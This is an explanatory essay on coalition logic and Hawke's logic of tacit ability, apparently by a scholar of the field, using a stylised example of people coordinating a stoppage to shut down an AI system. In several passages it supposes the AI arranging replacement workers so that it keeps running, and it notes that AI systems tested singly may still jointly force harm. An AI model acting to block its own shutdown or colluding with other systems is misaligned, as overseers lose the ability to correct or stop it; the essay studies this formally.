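# Can humanity force outcomes that people cannot coordinate on?

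## What does it mean to say that a group can force an outcome?

Coalition logic is a formal logic for reasoning about what groups of agents can bring about by acting together. The logician Marc Pauly presented it in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999) and published the standard account in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002). It is a modal logic, one of the logics that deal with what is possible or necessary as well as what is true. Researchers use it and related logics to analyse voting rules and systems of interacting software agents.

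In this logic, a coalition is any set of agents, whether or not they have ever met, agreed or communicated. A coalition can force an outcome when some combination of its members' actions guarantees that outcome, whatever everybody else does. All of humanity is therefore a coalition, and it can force a great many outcomes, because they would happen if eight billion people each took the right actions. The definition does not require that those people be able to work out what to do, agree on it and keep to it.

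### Agents, actions and outcomes

The definition uses a model that game theorists call a strategic game form. It has a finite set of agents, each with a list of available actions. Each agent picks one action at the same time, without seeing what the others pick, and a fixed rule assigns one outcome to each combination of choices. A full game also includes the agents' preferences over the outcomes, but coalition logic does not use these.

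Pauly's doctoral thesis, *Logic for Social Software* (2001), uses an example that computer scientists call the coordinated attack problem. Two generals must decide independently when to attack a common enemy. They win if both attack in the morning or both attack in the evening, and lose if they attack at different times.

| | General 2 attacks in the morning | General 2 attacks in the evening |
|---|---|---|
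| **General 1 attacks in the morning** | win | lose |
| **General 1 attacks in the evening** | lose | win |

A joint action of a coalition consists of one action for each member. The coalition of both generals has four joint actions, one for each cell of the table. General 1 alone also counts as a coalition, and he has two joint actions, one for each row.

### The definition of forcing

A coalition can force an outcome to have some property if it has a joint action that guarantees that property for every combination of actions by the agents outside the coalition. The coalition's joint action comes first, so the same joint action has to work against everything the outsiders might do.

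In the generals' case, General 1 cannot force a win alone. If he attacks in the morning, General 2 may attack in the evening, and if he attacks in the evening, General 2 may attack in the morning. By himself, he can guarantee only that the battle ends in victory or defeat, which is true whatever he does. Together, the two generals can force a win, because two of their joint actions guarantee it. They can also force a loss, because two other joint actions guarantee that. Saying that a group can force an outcome does not imply that anyone wants it.

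Theorists of social choice, the study of how individual votes or preferences combine into collective decisions, call this alpha-effectivity. They distinguish it from a weaker notion, beta-effectivity, in which for every combination of actions by the outsiders, the coalition has some reply that brings the outcome about. General 1 has this weaker power over victory, because for any hour General 2 chooses, General 1 has a matching choice. But to use this power he would have to know General 2's choice before making his own, and in the model he does not. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic in which agents choose in a stated order and the later ones know what the earlier ones chose. In one of its examples, an agent who cannot force a win when everyone moves at once can force it if she moves after a particular opponent.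 Ordinary coalition logic does not allow agents this advantage.

What each member of a group can force alone does not determine what the group can force together. Pauly's thesis shows this with two small games in which two players each choose left or right. In the first game, the result is *t* if both choose right and *s* otherwise. In the second, the result is always *s*. Each player has the same power in both games, since either can guarantee *s* alone and neither can guarantee *t*. But the pair can force *t* only in the first game, so the logic has to represent the power of groups separately from the power of individuals.

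### From committee votes to a logic

The economists Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg developed this way of describing power in 1982 to study voting in committees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) illustrates it with the Council of the early European Economic Community. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed twelve votes to pass. No country alone could rule out any result, and neither could Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg together, with five votes. France, Germany and Italy had twelve votes between them, so if the Council was deciding how many millions to spend on a scheme, those three could force any figure they chose.

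The encyclopedia also gives an example of a vote on such a budget. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg vote for zero, Belgium votes for two million and Italy for ten. Zero gets eleven votes, one short, so the Council reaches no decision, even though the six countries together had the power to force any of the budgets under consideration.

Pauly built a logical language on top of this notion. He was interested in what he and others called social software, meaning procedures such as voting rules and methods for dividing a cake. He wanted to prove that these procedures work as intended, much as computer scientists prove things about programs. The obvious starting point was an existing kind of logic for a single agent, which lists the states of the world that the agent can bring about. Pauly explains why giving every agent such a list is not enough. If agent 1 can bring about one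 state and agent 2 can bring about another, the lists don't determine what happens when both act at once. He therefore attached results to combinations of actions. Every state of the world comes with a game form of the kind described above, and the outcomes of that game form are the possible next states.

The central formula is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ. Here C is a coalition and φ is any statement that may be true or false of a state, such as "the battle is won". In words, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that coalition C can force φ in the next step. (Pauly mostly writes [C]φ. The double brackets come from a related logic and have become common.) Its exact truth condition, with D standing for all the agents outside C, is:

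> ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true at state s if and only if ∃a_C ∀a_D : φ is true at o_s(a_C, a_D)

The line is the earlier definition of forcing written in symbols. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". a_C is a joint action of the coalition, a_D is a joint action of the outsiders, and o_s is the rule that assigns the next state to each combination of actions available at s.

Alternating-time temporal logic extends the same idea over many steps. It replaces the single joint action with a joint strategy, a plan that fixes what each member does at every state the process may reach. It can express that C can force φ in the next step, that C can keep φ true forever, and that C can keep one thing true until another becomes true.

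### Guaranteeing an outcome and merely being able to reach it

"The coalition can force φ" means that the coalition can guarantee φ whatever everyone else does, not just that it could do something that leads to φ. General 1 could attack in the morning, and the attack could succeed, but he cannot force a victory. In matching pennies, which Pauly's thesis also uses, two players each lay down a coin. One wins if the faces match, and the other wins if they differ. Either player could win, and one of them certainly will, but neither can force a win because the result also depends on the other player's coin.

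In another example from the thesis, a person draws from a face-down deck of cards. She is certain to draw a card that is either red or black, but she cannot force either colour. Pauly treats this as a game against Nature, an additional agent that determines which card she gets. Because Nature counts as an agent, luck is one of the things that agents outside the group might do, and the ordinary definition covers it.

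The two readings are guaranteed to coincide only for the coalition of all agents. No one is outside that coalition, so the condition "whatever the others do" rules nothing out. All the agents together can force any outcome that some combination of their actions leads to, by choosing that combination. Pauly calls this a "dictatorship of the masses". For a smaller coalition, the readings coincide only in special cases, such as when no one outside it has a real choice.

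Even for the coalition of all agents, the result depends on the assumption that once every agent has acted, only one outcome is possible. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies this as one of three assumptions built into the standard models and constructs a logic without them. If the same combination of actions could end in several ways, all the agents together might reach an outcome without being able to guarantee it. Adding Nature as an agent restores the single outcome, but "all agents" then means everyone plus Nature, so a claim about that coalition is no longer a claim about people alone.

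### The stoppage example

Suppose the work of n people keeps an AI system running. Each person picks one of m dates on which to withdraw their work, or picks none, without seeing what the others pick. If at least k people pick the same date, the AI stops. Otherwise it keeps running.

We assume for now that the AI is passive. It is on the list of agents, but its only action is to carry on. This is the most favourable case for the people. Pauly notes, in a proof about adding agents to a model, that a new player with only one available action does not change the power of the others.

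In coalition logic, the people can force the AI to stop exactly when k is at most n. If k is at most n, everyone can pick the same date, any one of those available. At least k people have then picked it, so the AI stops, and no action of its own can prevent this. Because this joint action guarantees the stop, ⟨⟨People⟩⟩stop is true. If k is greater than n, the count falls short of k even when everyone picks the same date, so no joint action produces a stop and the formula is false.

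A group of c people can force the stop exactly when c is at least k, because in the worst case everyone else picks no date. It can guarantee that the AI keeps running exactly when c is greater than n − k, because then too few people remain to reach the threshold. With ten people and a threshold of six, any six can force the stop and any five can block it.

These conditions do not depend on the number of dates, m, as long as there is at least one. But the share of joint actions that succeed does depend on m. With ten people, a threshold of six and five dates, 737,130 of the 60,466,176 possible joint actions stop the AI, or about 1.2 per cent. With thirty dates, the share falls to roughly one in 158,000. These shares are not forecasts, since real people do not pick dates at random. In coalition logic, the formula is true in both cases because one successful joint action is enough to make it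 true.

*A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures* (Pauly 2001) describes a vote between two alternatives with an odd number of voters, in which any majority can force either result. Everyone who wants "yes" to win has one obvious thing to do, which is to vote "yes". In the stoppage example, by contrast, a person who wants the AI to stop must choose among m dates, and any of them is the right one if enough other people pick it. The logic gives the voters and the workers the same kind of power, although the workers face a coordination problem that the voters don't.

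The difference disappears because of how the definition treats the two sides. It covers everything that outsiders might do, including the worst. For the members, it requires only that a suitable joint action exists, as though one person were choosing for all of them. Pauly acknowledges that his logic can express what coalitions can achieve but not what they want to achieve. Even wanting the same thing would not be enough for the members to coordinate. In *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, the philosopher Peter Hawke points out that coalition logic and alternating-time temporal logic apparently assume perfectly reliable communication between members. Without that assumption, even if all ten people wanted the AI to stop and knew the rules, they would still need a way to pick the same date when five dates would serve equally well.

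## Why does coalition logic count a joint strategy as an ability?

In the stoppage example, coalition logic counts the ten people as able to stop the AI, even though nothing indicates which date they should pick. It does so because of its axioms, the principles from which all its other laws follow. These describe which combinations of actions exist in a game and what those combinations lead to, but not how the members of a group would arrive at one.

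### The five axioms

Pauly proved that five axioms are enough to derive every formula that is true in all models of this kind, given the ordinary rules of logic and a rule for replacing a statement with an equivalent one. In the table, N is the coalition of all agents, ∅ is the empty coalition, and B ∪ C is everyone in B or C. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as "the AI stops and does not stop", and ⊤ for a tautology, such as "the AI stops or does not stop". The signs ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then".

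| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩⊥ | No coalition can force a contradiction. |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩⊤ | Every coalition can force a tautology. |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ ∧ ψ) → ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ | Monotonicity: a coalition that can force two things at once can force the first of them. |
| (⟨⟨B⟩⟩φ ∧ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ) → ⟨⟨B ∪ C⟩⟩(φ ∧ ψ), if B and C have no common member | Superadditivity: two separate coalitions can together force both of the things that each can force alone. |
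| ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩¬φ → ⟨⟨N⟩⟩φ | All agents together can force anything that is still possible. |

The first two hold because every coalition has at least one joint action and every combination of actions leads to an outcome in which contradictions are false and tautologies are true. Monotonicity is also straightforward, since a joint action that guarantees "the AI stops and nobody is hurt" also guarantees that the AI stops.

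The empty coalition has only one joint action, which contains no individual actions, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ is true only if φ comes about whatever all the agents do. The last axiom holds because, if the empty coalition cannot force not-φ, at least one combination of everyone's actions leads to φ, and all agents together can choose it.

### Who merges the joint actions?

Pauly calls superadditivity the most interesting of the principles, and describes it as the one that governs the formation of coalitions. The proof has three lines. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, gives it in essentially this form:

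1. B has a joint action b that guarantees φ whatever everyone else does, and C has a joint action c that guarantees ψ whatever everyone else does.
2. B and C have no common member, so b and c together assign exactly one action to each member of B ∪ C. The pair (b, c) is therefore a joint action of B ∪ C.
3. Whatever the remaining agents do, the members of B are doing b, so φ comes true, and the members of C are doing c, so ψ comes true.

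The merging happens in the second line, and the logician does it. He or she takes one entry from B's list of joint actions and one from C's, and writes them down side by side. The members of B need not know that C exists. (Once the members have to choose for themselves without communicating, superadditivity can fail.)

The condition that the two coalitions share no members is essential. The ten people can force everyone to stop on the first date, and they can force everyone to stop on the second, but they cannot force both, because each person picks only one date. If five people follow the first plan and five follow the second, neither date reaches the threshold of six and the AI keeps running.

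Superadditivity can be applied repeatedly. Each person can ensure that he or she stops work on the first date by picking it. By superadditivity, the first two people can together ensure that they both stop on that date. Adding the others one at a time, we find after n − 1 applications in total that all n people together can ensure that everyone stops on the first date. If k is at most n, at least k people have then picked the same date, and monotonicity gives ⟨⟨People⟩⟩stop. The argument therefore derives a collective power to shut down an AI from facts nobody would dispute about each person's control over his or her own work.

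The same steps would work with the second date, or with a different date for each person. With different dates, they prove that the people can force a scattered stoppage, which achieves nothing. The proof yields a simultaneous stoppage only because the logician wrote the same date into all n starting points. Choosing a common date was the entire coordination problem, and the logician did that before first applying the axiom.

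The result does not depend on the members being strong individually. Pauly shows that a game in which some individual can force anything the whole group can must be a dictatorship, where one person's choice settles the outcome. In every other game, people can sometimes achieve more together than any of them can alone. In his account, merging the members' choices makes the formulas harder to work with but places no burden on the members. Deciding whether a formula can be true at all would otherwise be NP-complete, but it becomes PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder.

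### What the people can force, the AI cannot prevent

Superadditivity and the ban on contradictions together yield a further law, regularity. Let D again be all the agents outside C. Suppose that C could force φ and D could force not-φ. The two coalitions have no common member, so by superadditivity they could together force "φ and not-φ". That is a contradiction, which no coalition can force, so the supposition is false:

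> ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ → ¬⟨⟨D⟩⟩¬φ

Pauly treats this as a basic consistency requirement. Without it, both sides could use their power and leave the world in an impossible state.

Suppose all the people are on one side and an AI is on the other. By regularity, if the people can force a shutdown, the AI cannot force its own continued running. Yet with ten people, a threshold of six and five dates, the AI keeps running under nearly 99 per cent of the people's joint actions. Regularity therefore offers little reassurance, and even less when the AI can act.

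The converse of regularity, which Pauly calls maximality, is that if C cannot force φ, the outsiders can force not-φ. It holds in games where players take turns, because one player alone decides each step. It also happens to hold among the people in the stoppage example. Any five of the ten are too few to force the stop, and the other five can block it.

When one side cannot force an outcome, the other side cannot always force the opposite. Wang proves this with matching pennies, where neither player can force a win. The same is true of the stoppage example if the AI can arrange replacement workers for one date, chosen at the same time as the people choose theirs, and a stoppage on that date fails. With ten people and a threshold of six, only one date can have enough people to reach the threshold. The people cannot force the stop, because the AI might have covered the date they pick, but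 the AI cannot force itself to keep running either, since they might pick a date it has not covered.

The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers:

> C cannot force φ: ∀a_C ∃a_D : φ is false at o_s(a_C, a_D)
>
> D can force not-φ: ∃a_D ∀a_C : φ is false at o_s(a_C, a_D)

The first line gives D only beta-effectivity, a reply to each choice C might make. The second gives D the power to force not-φ without knowing C's choice. So if C cannot force φ, it doesn't follow that D can force not-φ.

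### Which distributions of power come from a game?

Pauly had a precise reason for choosing these axioms. He wanted them to capture the patterns of power that games produce, and he stated the connection with effectivity functions. An effectivity function is a table that lists, for each coalition, the sets of outcomes to which it can confine the result. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, use a game in which two people each choose between Bach and Stravinsky. They may both end up at Bach, both at Stravinsky, or apart. These are the smallest sets on each coalition's list:

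| Coalition | Smallest sets of outcomes to which it can confine the result |
|---|---|
| Nobody | {both at Bach, both at Stravinsky, apart} |
| Either person alone | {both at Bach, apart} or {both at Stravinsky, apart} |
| Both people | {both at Bach} or {both at Stravinsky} or {apart} |

The table lists only powers, not actions. Pauly called such a table playable if it satisfies the five axioms, restated for sets of outcomes. In his representation theorem, he claimed that a table is playable exactly when some game produces it.

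It is easy to check that any game yields a table that satisfies the axioms. For the other direction, Pauly had to build a game from any table that satisfies them. In this game, each player submits one set of outcomes from the list of each coalition he or she belongs to, the number of some player, and a rule for picking one outcome from any set. The procedure sorts the players into groups whose members named the same set for their group, then keeps only the outcomes that are in every group's set. Superadditivity and the ban on contradictions ensure that at least one outcome remains. The sum of the submitted numbers determines whose rule picks the final outcome.

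In this game, the members of a coalition use its power by all naming the same set, each without seeing what the others name. They could easily name different sets, but the theorem requires only that matching submissions exist. The central construction in Pauly's proof therefore contains a coordination problem, and the coalition counts as having the power even though its members might fail to solve it.

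Goranko and colleagues found that the construction does not always work. Their counterexample has one player and infinitely many outcomes, the natural numbers. The player can confine the result to any infinite set, such as the even numbers, but not to any finite one. The empty coalition can confine it to any set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. This table satisfies all five axioms, but no game produces it. In a game, each of the player's actions would lead to a single number, such as 7, so the player could confine the result to the finite set {7}.

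Pauly's proof fails for the empty coalition and, as a result, for the coalition of all agents. The proof fixes what a coalition's members submit and works out the consequences, but the empty coalition has no members. Goranko and colleagues repair the theorem by adding the condition that whenever all agents together can confine the result to a set, they can also force some single outcome in it. They call the tables that meet this condition truly playable and prove that these are exactly the ones that games produce.

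The correction makes no difference when there are finitely many outcomes, as in the stoppage example, because every playable table is then truly playable. Goranko and colleagues show that the formulas of coalition logic cannot distinguish playable tables from truly playable ones, so the correction does not change the axioms, which remain complete for games.

The theorem shows that the axioms separate the conceivable distributions of power that some set of rules could produce from those that no rules could. The axioms were never meant to explain how a group organises itself, and a description of games doesn't need to. But it is a mistake to read a formula about the rules of a game as a prediction about the players.

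### Actions that get in each other's way

Yinfeng Li and Fengkui Ju also find the axioms too strong, but for reasons unrelated to communication. *A minimal coalition logic* rejects three assumptions, including determinism, which says that the actions of all the agents together lead to a single outcome. Adding Nature as an agent is meant to restore determinism, but Li and Ju doubt that this always makes sense. If two people throw a vase out of a window and it breaks, it seems strange to say that an action by Nature helped break it.

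A second assumption, seriality, is that every coalition always has an available joint action. Li and Ju point out that players of rock-paper-scissors have nothing left to do once somebody has won. Such exceptions matter little in practice, since one can usually add "do nothing" to everyone's list of actions.

Li and Ju's case against the independence of agents bears on superadditivity. Independence means that if two separate coalitions each have an available joint action, the combination is available too. Li and Ju describe a room with two people and one chair, where either person can sit down but both cannot do so at once. In a more serious example, Adam and Bob are shut in a laboratory where toxic gas may soon leak, and there is only one gas mask. Adam can ensure his own survival by putting it on, and so can Bob, but together they cannot ensure that both survive. The logician's pair (b,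 c) does not exist here, so the proof of superadditivity fails at its second line.

Li and Ju reject the reply that the two people can both *try* to sit, because it would make every joint action available and so make the notion of availability meaningless. It would also be unclear what happens when both try, which brings back the problem with determinism.

Their minimal logic therefore counts an action as available if it can be carried out alongside at least one combination of actions by the others. A serious drawback is that the logic loses regularity as well as superadditivity. Adam can force "Adam is wearing the mask" by taking it, and Bob can force "Adam is not wearing the mask" by taking it. Both claims are true in the minimal logic because each man's action is available if the other leaves the mask alone. If people and an AI were competing for a single control in the same way, the people's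 ability to force a shutdown would no longer imply that the AI could not force the opposite.

Dropping the assumption of independence solves a different problem from dropping the assumption of communication. Adam and Bob have only one mask, however long they talk. The ten people in the stoppage example could all pick the same date, but they have no way to settle on one. Under the minimal logic, they still count as able to stop the AI, because that logic changes which joint actions exist but keeps the rule that one suitable joint action is enough.

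Li and Ju use "available" in what they call an ontic sense, which concerns how things are, not what anyone knows or wants. A joint action can be available to a coalition that does not know about it, does not want to perform it, or would break the law by doing so. They also keep the axiom that a larger coalition can force whatever a smaller one can. They consider the objection that too many cooks spoil the broth, and reply that the ability in question is not an ontic one when more people really do achieve less.

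In a companion paper, *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024), Li and Ju work out all eight logics that result from keeping or dropping each of the three assumptions. They accept that the assumptions are reasonable in many cases. For example, independence holds in rock-paper-scissors, where no player's choice interferes with another's. The stoppage example satisfies all three assumptions. Each person can choose not to pick a date, nobody's choice prevents anyone else's, and the count determines whether the AI stops. Its coordination problem therefore arises in all eight logics.

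### Inability does not add up

Ability accumulates as coalitions combine. Wang studies what happens to inability, which in this logic is the absence of an ability, so C is unable to force φ if ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true. Wang proves that adding a symbol for inability doesn't let the logic express anything new, but the symbol makes the pattern easier to see.

Wang's proof uses a game of the same form as Pauly's left-and-right example, in which two players can force a result together that neither can force alone. So two groups B and C may be able to force φ together even if neither can force it alone. With a threshold of six, neither of two separate groups of three people can force the stoppage, but all six together can.

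If two groups together cannot force an outcome, neither can force it alone. A proof that a large coalition cannot force an outcome therefore applies to every group within it, but proofs about the smaller groups, however many, do not show that the whole coalition cannot force it. So testing AI systems one at a time is not enough to establish that they cannot bring about an outcome together.

Even a proof that the whole collection cannot force a harmful outcome would not rule that outcome out. Wang warns that harm may still occur when an AI system is unable to force it. The system cannot guarantee the harm whatever others do, but what they actually do may let it happen.

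For the coalition of all agents, inability becomes something much stronger:

> ¬⟨⟨N⟩⟩φ ↔ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩¬φ

The sign ↔ means "if and only if". All agents together are unable to force φ only if φ is impossible, meaning that no combination of their actions leads to it. In this logic, disorganisation never makes a coalition unable to do something. Ten people who have no means of agreeing on a date have the same abilities as ten people who agreed on one last week. Wang acknowledges that the framework does not distinguish being unable to do something from not knowing that one is able to, and that it cannot describe a group that becomes able by learning to coordinate.

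## What can a group force if its members cannot communicate?

In 2017 Hawke published a logic for groups whose members have to act without first exchanging any information. It uses the same games as coalition logic, keeps all of its formulas, and adds ((C))φ, which means that coalition C can force φ even if its members cannot communicate. Hawke's logic calls this C's tacit ability to force φ. The term "tacit" comes from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who called games tacit when the players have no reliable way to communicate and vocal when they can talk at will.

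### Does coalition logic assume that people can talk?

Hawke begins with a version of the two generals problem in which each general knows that the other is there and wants the same thing, but they cannot send messages and have never agreed on a time to attack. He judges that they cannot force a victory, although they might win by luck. Coalition logic implies that they can force one, which would be right if they could talk, so he concludes that ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ actually describes what C can force in a vocal game.

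Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance had made much the same complaint in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* (2007). If a team has several incompatible working plans, having a working plan is enough only if the members can communicate to settle on one.

Hawke makes this precise in terms of what each member knows when choosing. A member knows her own action but not the others', so unless her own action guarantees φ whatever the others do, she doesn't know that φ will come about. If the members told one another what they had chosen, each would have the group's distributed knowledge, which is everything they would know if they pooled what each of them knows. Hawke proves that ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true exactly when C has a joint action for which this pooled knowledge would include that φ is coming about. In the generals' case, neither knows that an attack in the morning will succeed, but both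 would know it if they shared their choices and found that they matched.

A defender of coalition logic could reply that it assumes nothing about communication, because it describes only which actions the rules allow and what follows from them. Li and Ju's "ontic" reading of availability is of this kind. Hawke accepts that ability can be understood this way, but thinks this leaves out what people need to know to have a winning strategy. He also sees little difference between being unable to guarantee an outcome and having an ability to guarantee it that one cannot use. The reply seems fair as a defence of the mathematics, but it does not justify moving from the formula to a claim about what the generals can actually bring about, because that step requires communication.

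### What the members still know and want

Hawke removes communication and specifies four other assumptions, because leaving them vague would make it hard to tell why a group fails. He thinks coalition logic also relies on these four assumptions, all of which involve common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

- Solidarity: every member treats the coalition's goal as his or her own, and it is common knowledge who the members are and that they do this.
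- Minimal rationality: a member who has an action that guarantees the goal takes such an action, and no member willingly takes an action that guarantees failure. This too is common knowledge in the coalition.
- Complete information: the structure of the game, including every available action and the outcome of every combination, is common knowledge.
- Perfect information: the current state of the game is common knowledge.

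Two more stories about the generals show what the last two assumptions exclude. In one, the generals can talk, but they will win only if they attack during the changing of the guard, and neither knows when that is. Their information about the current state is imperfect. In the other, they can also talk, but one arrogant general wrongly believes that her army could win alone and that her colleague's incompetent troops would get in the way. Her information about the structure of the game is wrong. Neither pair can force a victory just by talking about when to attack.

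Solidarity matters because communication is not always enough for coordination. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players may talk and still betray each other unless they can make binding commitments. By assuming solidarity, Hawke can treat "able to communicate" and "able to coordinate" as the same condition. He also sets aside the psychological cues that make one option stand out from equally good ones. This leaves a group of well-informed people who share an aim but do not know what the others are about to do.

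### Three games with two actions each

Hawke tests intuitions about groups whose members cannot communicate on small games for two agents, Ann and Ben. They each choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and they share the goal of success.

| Game | Both choose 0 | Ann 0, Ben 1 | Ann 1, Ben 0 | Both choose 1 | Can they force success by talking? | Can they force it without talking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
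| Match on either action | success | failure | failure | success | yes | no |
| Fail only if both choose 1 | success | success | success | failure | yes | yes |
| Succeed only if both choose 0 | success | failure | failure | failure | yes | yes |

The matching game is the generals' problem again, and nothing tells Ann which action Ben will take.

If two players lose only when both choose 1, either can guarantee success alone by choosing 0. Minimal rationality ensures that they succeed, and neither has to predict the other's choice.

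In the game with a single successful combination, Ann cannot guarantee success by choosing 0, because Ben might choose 1. But choosing 1 would make failure certain, and Ben shares her goal, so she can rely on him not to do it. He can rely on her in the same way. They therefore both choose 0 without talking, just as they would have agreed to do if they could talk.

### The definition of tacit ability

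Hawke's definition turns this reasoning into a procedure. For a given goal φ, first remove every action that its owner knows must defeat φ. Then check whether some member of the coalition has an action that is sure to bring φ about, given that the other members use only actions that remain. In symbols:

> ((C))φ is true at state s if and only if ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true at s and ∃i ∃a_i ∀a_R : φ is true at o_s(a_i, a_R)

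Here i is a member of C, a_i is one of i's actions, and a_R is a combination of actions by everyone else. The quantifier ∀a_R covers every combination in which the other members of C use only the remaining actions. Agents outside C may do anything, since nobody can rely on them to want φ.

Requiring ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ to be true prevents the whole condition from holding vacuously. If φ were impossible, the procedure would remove every action, and the rest of the condition would be true only because no combination was left to serve as a counterexample.

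In the matching game, the procedure removes nothing, because each action succeeds with one of the other player's actions. But no action is sure to succeed, so the players lack tacit ability. In the game where only a pair of 0s succeeds, the procedure removes 1 for both players, and 0 is then sure to succeed. One round of removal is enough when both players belong to the coalition, because any action of Ann's that remains succeeds with some action of Ben's, which must then remain as well.

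Hawke also states the definition in public announcement logic, a logic of how people's knowledge changes when a fact becomes public. He treats the removal of actions as the announcement, although nobody announces anything. The members reach the same conclusion separately, from what they all know about the game and each other. Hawke proves that the two versions are equivalent.

Hawke's definition requires only one member to have an action that guarantees success. *A Modal Logic for Joint Abilities under Strategy Commitments* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes it as though every combination of the remaining actions had to succeed. On that reading, Ann and Ben would lack tacit ability in the game that they lose only by both choosing 1, because both actions remain, so they could still both choose 1. Under Hawke's definition they have it, because Ann can guarantee success by choosing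 0, and minimal rationality means that she will take such an action.

### Axioms that connect the two abilities

For games with two agents, Hawke keeps the axioms of coalition logic for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ and adds five for tacit ability. In the table, i is a single agent.

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| ((C))φ → ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ | What a coalition can force without communication, it can force with communication. |
| ⟨⟨i⟩⟩φ → ((i))φ | What one agent can force does not depend on communication. |
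| ((B))φ → ((C))φ, if every member of B is in C | Adding members never removes a tacit ability. |
| If ¬⟨⟨i⟩⟩φ and ¬⟨⟨i⟩⟩¬φ for every member i of C, then ¬((C))φ | If no member can alone guarantee the goal or its failure, the coalition has no tacit ability to force it. |
| ¬((∅))⊤ | The empty coalition has no tacit abilities, even over tautologies. |

Together, the first two axioms imply that ((i))φ and ⟨⟨i⟩⟩φ are equivalent. A person acting alone has nobody to coordinate with, so the two notions can differ only for groups.

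The fourth axiom applies to the matching game. Neither Ann nor Ben can guarantee success alone, so neither starts with a sure action. They also have no actions that guarantee failure, so ruling out such actions cannot create a sure one. The axiom is slightly surprising because it makes the power to ruin a goal useful to people who share that goal. In the third game, Ann can rely on Ben to avoid 1 only because 1 would guarantee failure.

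The last axiom differs from coalition logic, where even the empty coalition can force a tautology. The empty coalition has no tacit ability, because tacit ability requires a member with a sure action.

These axioms are complete when combined with a rule that lets one replace a goal with a logically equivalent one. This means that every formula that is true in all two-player games of this kind follows from the axioms and the rule. Hawke also shows that an algorithm can decide whether a formula is true in all such games.

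### Why separate abilities may not combine

Superadditivity is missing from the list for tacit ability. To see why, suppose Ann and Ben must each stop work on either the first date or the second. The table below lists four goals they might have. The middle two rows have the same pattern as the game Hawke uses against superadditivity, with dates in place of 0 and 1.

| Goal | Both choose the first date | Ann first, Ben second | Ann second, Ben first | Both choose the second date |
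|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop on the first date | true | false | false | false |
| Ann stops no later than Ben | true | true | false | true |
| Ben stops no later than Ann | true | false | true | true |
| They stop on the same date | true | false | false | true |

Ann can ensure that she stops no later than Ben by choosing the first date, and Ben can ensure that he stops no later than Ann in the same way. In coalition logic, superadditivity lets them combine these abilities to achieve both goals, which means stopping on the same date. But this is the matching game, so they have no tacit ability to do it.

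Ann and Ben can each guarantee either of the two goals, so they would have to agree on who ensures which. Whoever chooses the first date cannot stop later than the other, and whoever chooses the second cannot stop earlier. If both decide to ensure that Ann stops no later than Ben, Ann chooses the first date and Ben the second, and they stop on different dates. This problem does not arise in the proof of superadditivity, because the logician who combines their actions also decides who ensures which goal.

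### Why a less demanding goal can be harder

Tacit ability does not obey monotonicity either. The same table shows that a coalition may be able to force one thing but not another that follows from it. If Ann and Ben share the goal of both stopping on the first date, choosing the second date is sure to fail, so both choose the first and succeed. If their goal is only to stop on the same date, either date could work, so they cannot tacitly force that goal, even though they would meet it if both stopped on the first date. Another of Hawke's games has this pattern, and Liu and colleagues use the same pattern to show that monotonicity fails in their logic.

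Ann and Ben can guarantee that they both stop on the first date, but they cannot guarantee that they stop on the same date. ((C))φ is better read as a statement about what would happen if φ were the members' shared goal, and the result seems paradoxical when it is read as a statement about outcomes alone. The more demanding goal names a date, and by the assumption of solidarity everyone knows the goal, so everyone knows the date. Ann and Ben cannot get the same benefit by privately adopting the narrower goal, because each would have to know that the other had also picked the first date. A group that cannot communicate may therefore do better with a precise demand that has somehow become common knowledge than with a flexible one that leaves its members free to choose.

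Ghaderi and colleagues had already found a failure of this kind among agents who take turns and see each other's moves. Agent P moves first and knows whether a certain statement is true. Agent Q moves second and does not know, but knows that P does. In one task, P must take a particular action if the statement is true and avoid it if it is false, while Q must do the reverse. They can do this because Q can watch P and do the opposite. In an easier task, Q's part is the same but P may do anything. Q can then learn nothing from watching P, because P is not required to make any particular move, so the pair can no longer be sure of success.

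### One date or two

Hawke proves that tacit ability cannot be expressed in the language of coalition logic, so it is more than a convenient abbreviation. The proof uses two games that correspond exactly to small versions of the stoppage example.

Suppose there are two people, a stoppage needs both of them, and the AI is passive. If there is only one date, each person can pick it or pick none, and the AI stops only if both pick it. This is the game in which only one combination of choices succeeds. Picking none guarantees failure, so both people pick the date and therefore have a tacit ability to stop the AI.

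With two dates, the game looks like this:

| | Ben picks the first date | Ben picks the second date | Ben picks none |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann picks the first date** | AI stops | AI runs | AI runs |
| **Ann picks the second date** | AI runs | AI stops | AI runs |
| **Ann picks none** | AI runs | AI runs | AI runs |

Again, they can rule out picking none. That leaves the two dates and the matching game, so they have no tacit ability. Because the extra date gives them another way to succeed, they can no longer be sure of succeeding.

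In coalition logic the two situations are the same. Whether there is one date or two, either Ann or Ben alone can keep the AI running, but neither alone can force it to stop. Together, they can force either result.

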